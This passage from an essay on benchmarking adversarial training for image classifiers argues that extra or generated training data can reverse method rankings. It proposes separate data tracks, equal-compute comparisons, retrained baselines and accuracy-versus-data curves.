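| 800 epochs instead of 400 | −1.44 | +1.97 | 20 million generated |

The AWP figures come from RobustBench and show its lead over TRADES without extra data and over Carmon and colleagues' network with external images, using the same architecture within each comparison. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the published TRADES network trained against a slightly smaller perturbation. But a large drop in AWP's lead with external images would make sense, because much of its benefit without extra data may come from reducing robust overfitting, which the external images already prevent.

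AutoAugment can help without extra data and hurt with it. On CIFAR-10, it raised the score of Cui and colleagues' method from 57.09% to 57.62% without extra data. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.86% when they trained with a million generated images. The two experiments used different losses and networks, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the reversal. Even without extra data, AutoAugment did not help Carmon and colleagues' overfitted baseline.

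Of the distortion methods that Wang and colleagues considered, IDBH, which was designed for adversarial training, gives the best robustness when there is no additional data. With a million generated images, it scored 63.24%, no better than simple cropping and flipping. Comparing distortion methods only on the original training set would therefore favour IDBH, even though it has no advantage over cropping and flipping for a network trained with generated images.

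Even basic settings such as batch size can need changing when data is added. An earlier study tested batch sizes from 64 to 512 on CIFAR-10 without extra data and found 128 best. With five million generated images, Wang and colleagues got 63.90% with batches of 128 and 65.50% with batches of 2,048. This 1.6-point difference is over three times the gain from the new loss with generated data. Someone who adds images to an old method without retuning it could easily underestimate that method.

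Limited data can also make a change look less useful than it is. Without extra data, the LAS-AT method gained 1.35 points when its developers replaced WRN-34-10 with the much larger WRN-70-16. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.2 points with a million generated images and 3.5 with 50 million, although the training settings weren't identical. The benefit of a larger network therefore seems to grow with the amount of data, while the benefit of preventing overfitting disappears.

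These cases don't show how often extra data changes the order of methods, because researchers have tested few methods both ways. MART, a loss that treats misclassified images differently, appears in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table only with external data. It scores 56.29%, more than three points below Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. The table has no MART entry without external data, so we can't tell whether the order would be different in that setting. The methods with published results in both settings may also be the ones that did well in both.

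Evidence from larger datasets supports the same conclusion. Gadre and colleagues compared ways of filtering web images in experiments of four sizes. The rankings at different sizes were similar, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But the filter that performed best at the largest size, with 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, ranked fourth of seven at the smallest. Small experiments are useful for discarding poor methods, but they don't reliably identify the best one.

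### Separate tracks

One alternative is to keep several rankings, each with its own rule about data. DataComp, a benchmark by Gadre and colleagues, has two such tracks. Participants in the filtering track choose images from a fixed pool, while those in the Bring Your Own Data track may use any source that doesn't overlap with the test sets. The organisers fix the network, training code and computing budget in both tracks, so that differences in results come from the data.

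Gadre and colleagues considered comparing only datasets of equal size but rejected this as "flawed", because whoever builds a dataset chooses its final size. The real constraints are the number of candidate images and the computation needed for training. They therefore fix the pool of candidate images and the number of images processed in training, counting repeats. If training processes 12.8 billion images, it makes two passes through a dataset of 6.4 billion or four through one of 3.2 billion.

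This freedom led to the discovery that training on a well-chosen 1.4 billion images gave higher accuracy on ImageNet (79.2%) than training on the whole pool of 12.8 billion with the same computation (72.3%). A fixed training set would have ruled out this finding.

A similar scheme for robustness could have three tracks: original images only, generated images from models trained only on the originals, and any data at all. Entrants in the middle track would have to declare their generator's training data, and pretrained networks would belong in the open track unless they were trained only on the benchmark's data. The scheme would make RobustBench's distinctions clearer, but it would still depend on honest and complete reporting. DataComp reduces this problem by scoring the datasets that participants submit, using standard training code. Because the code is fixed, this approach suits comparisons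 of datasets but not of training methods.

DataComp also accommodates small groups by letting participants choose a size that fits their computing budget and compete with others who have the same budget. A single training run takes about four hours on one A100 processor at the smallest size and roughly 40,000 processor-hours at the largest.

### Equal computation

Another option is to fix the amount of training compute and let each group decide how to use it. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the training compute of the previous record network and beat it with a smaller network and more images. They also matched the older network's robustness with 20% less computation. A rule that fixed the training data, including the number of images, would have excluded this improvement.

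Comparing models trained with equal computation also gives a good estimate of how much extra data helps. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch experiments, every WRN-28-10 processed the same number of images, counting repeats, whether or not its training set included generated images. More training steps therefore can't explain the ten-point gain from adding 50 million generated images.

Methods should be allowed to use less than the full computation budget, because long training without extra data leads to robust overfitting. A fair baseline for the network trained on generated images could stop early or use the remaining computation for a larger network. The total should also include the computation used to train the generator and generate the images, unless both are freely available to everyone.

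Comparisons should also count computation at test time. Wang and colleagues note that cleaning images with a diffusion model before classification requires at least tens of times as much computation per image. Two defences with equal training budgets can therefore differ greatly in how much computation they need at test time. A fixed computing budget is best suited to comparing recipes. It isn't enough for comparing algorithms, since one side might use its budget to get better data.

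### Retraining the baselines

Researchers can test whether an algorithm helps when data is plentiful by retraining older methods on the same enlarged dataset. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena et al., 2018) set a useful precedent in non-robust classification. Papers in that field claimed large gains from unlabelled images, but their baselines varied widely, with two papers reporting error rates up to 15 points apart for supposedly the same network trained on the same labelled images.

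Oliver and colleagues tested every method with the same network and gave each, including the baseline without unlabelled data, 1,000 trials to find good settings. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated the other training images as unlabelled. In one method's original paper, unlabelled images cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new comparison, they cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain fell from 22.5 points to 3.9, largely because the baseline was much better.

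They also tested two alternatives that papers on semi-supervised learning often left out. A stronger network trained on the 4,000 labelled images alone had an error rate of 13.4%, close to the best semi-supervised result of 13.13% on the standard network. Pretraining the standard network on labelled ImageNet pictures gave an error rate of 12.09%, better than any of the semi-supervised methods. When they removed the 252 ImageNet classes most like those in CIFAR-10, the error rate rose to 12.91%, which was still better than the semi-supervised results.

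Comparisons in adversarial training need the same care. Carmon and colleagues' gain from unlabelled images looked larger against their overfitted baseline than against one whose training was stopped early. A convincing test would give the old and new methods the same images, network and computing budget, and tune both. Cui and colleagues did much of this with generated images, though they reused settings that Wang and colleagues had chosen for the older loss. Any resulting bias probably favoured the older loss.

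The drawback is that every new paper would have to retrain several older methods, and tuning each of them 1,000 times would be infeasible for adversarial training. A shared set of generated images, with published results for well-tuned baselines, would avoid most of this repeated work.

The choice of shared images also matters. Oliver and colleagues found that unlabelled images from the wrong classes can make an ordinary classifier perform worse than it would with no unlabelled data, and they left Tiny Images out of their experiments for this reason. If one adversarial training method is less affected by irrelevant images than another, their ranking could depend on how well the shared images were filtered.

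### Reporting a curve

The most informative alternative is to report robust accuracy for several amounts of data and computation. Oliver and colleagues recommend varying both the labelled and the unlabelled data, because the methods they tested responded differently. On SVHN, all of them stopped improving after about 80,000 unlabelled images, and two seemed to get slightly worse with more.

For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues show how one method's robustness changes as the number of generated images rises from zero to 50 million. Bartoldson and colleagues provide a formula that also covers network size and image quality. Neither result compares algorithms directly. That would take a curve for each algorithm, to show whether one is better at every amount of data or whether the curves cross.

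Curves that cross would explain disagreements that a single number can't. For example, CutMix clearly helped Rebuffi and colleagues' large network, trained without extra data, but slightly harmed Wang and colleagues' smaller one, trained with a million generated images. There is no general answer to whether CutMix is a good technique, but a curve could show how much data of a given quality makes it unnecessary.

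Curves require more training runs, and detecting differences of a few tenths of a point requires repeated runs at each amount of data. A group that can't do that many runs could report two results for each method, one with the original training set and one with a million published generated images. Two results can't show how much data it takes for a gain to disappear, but they would have been enough to show that IDBH's advantage is gone with a million generated images.
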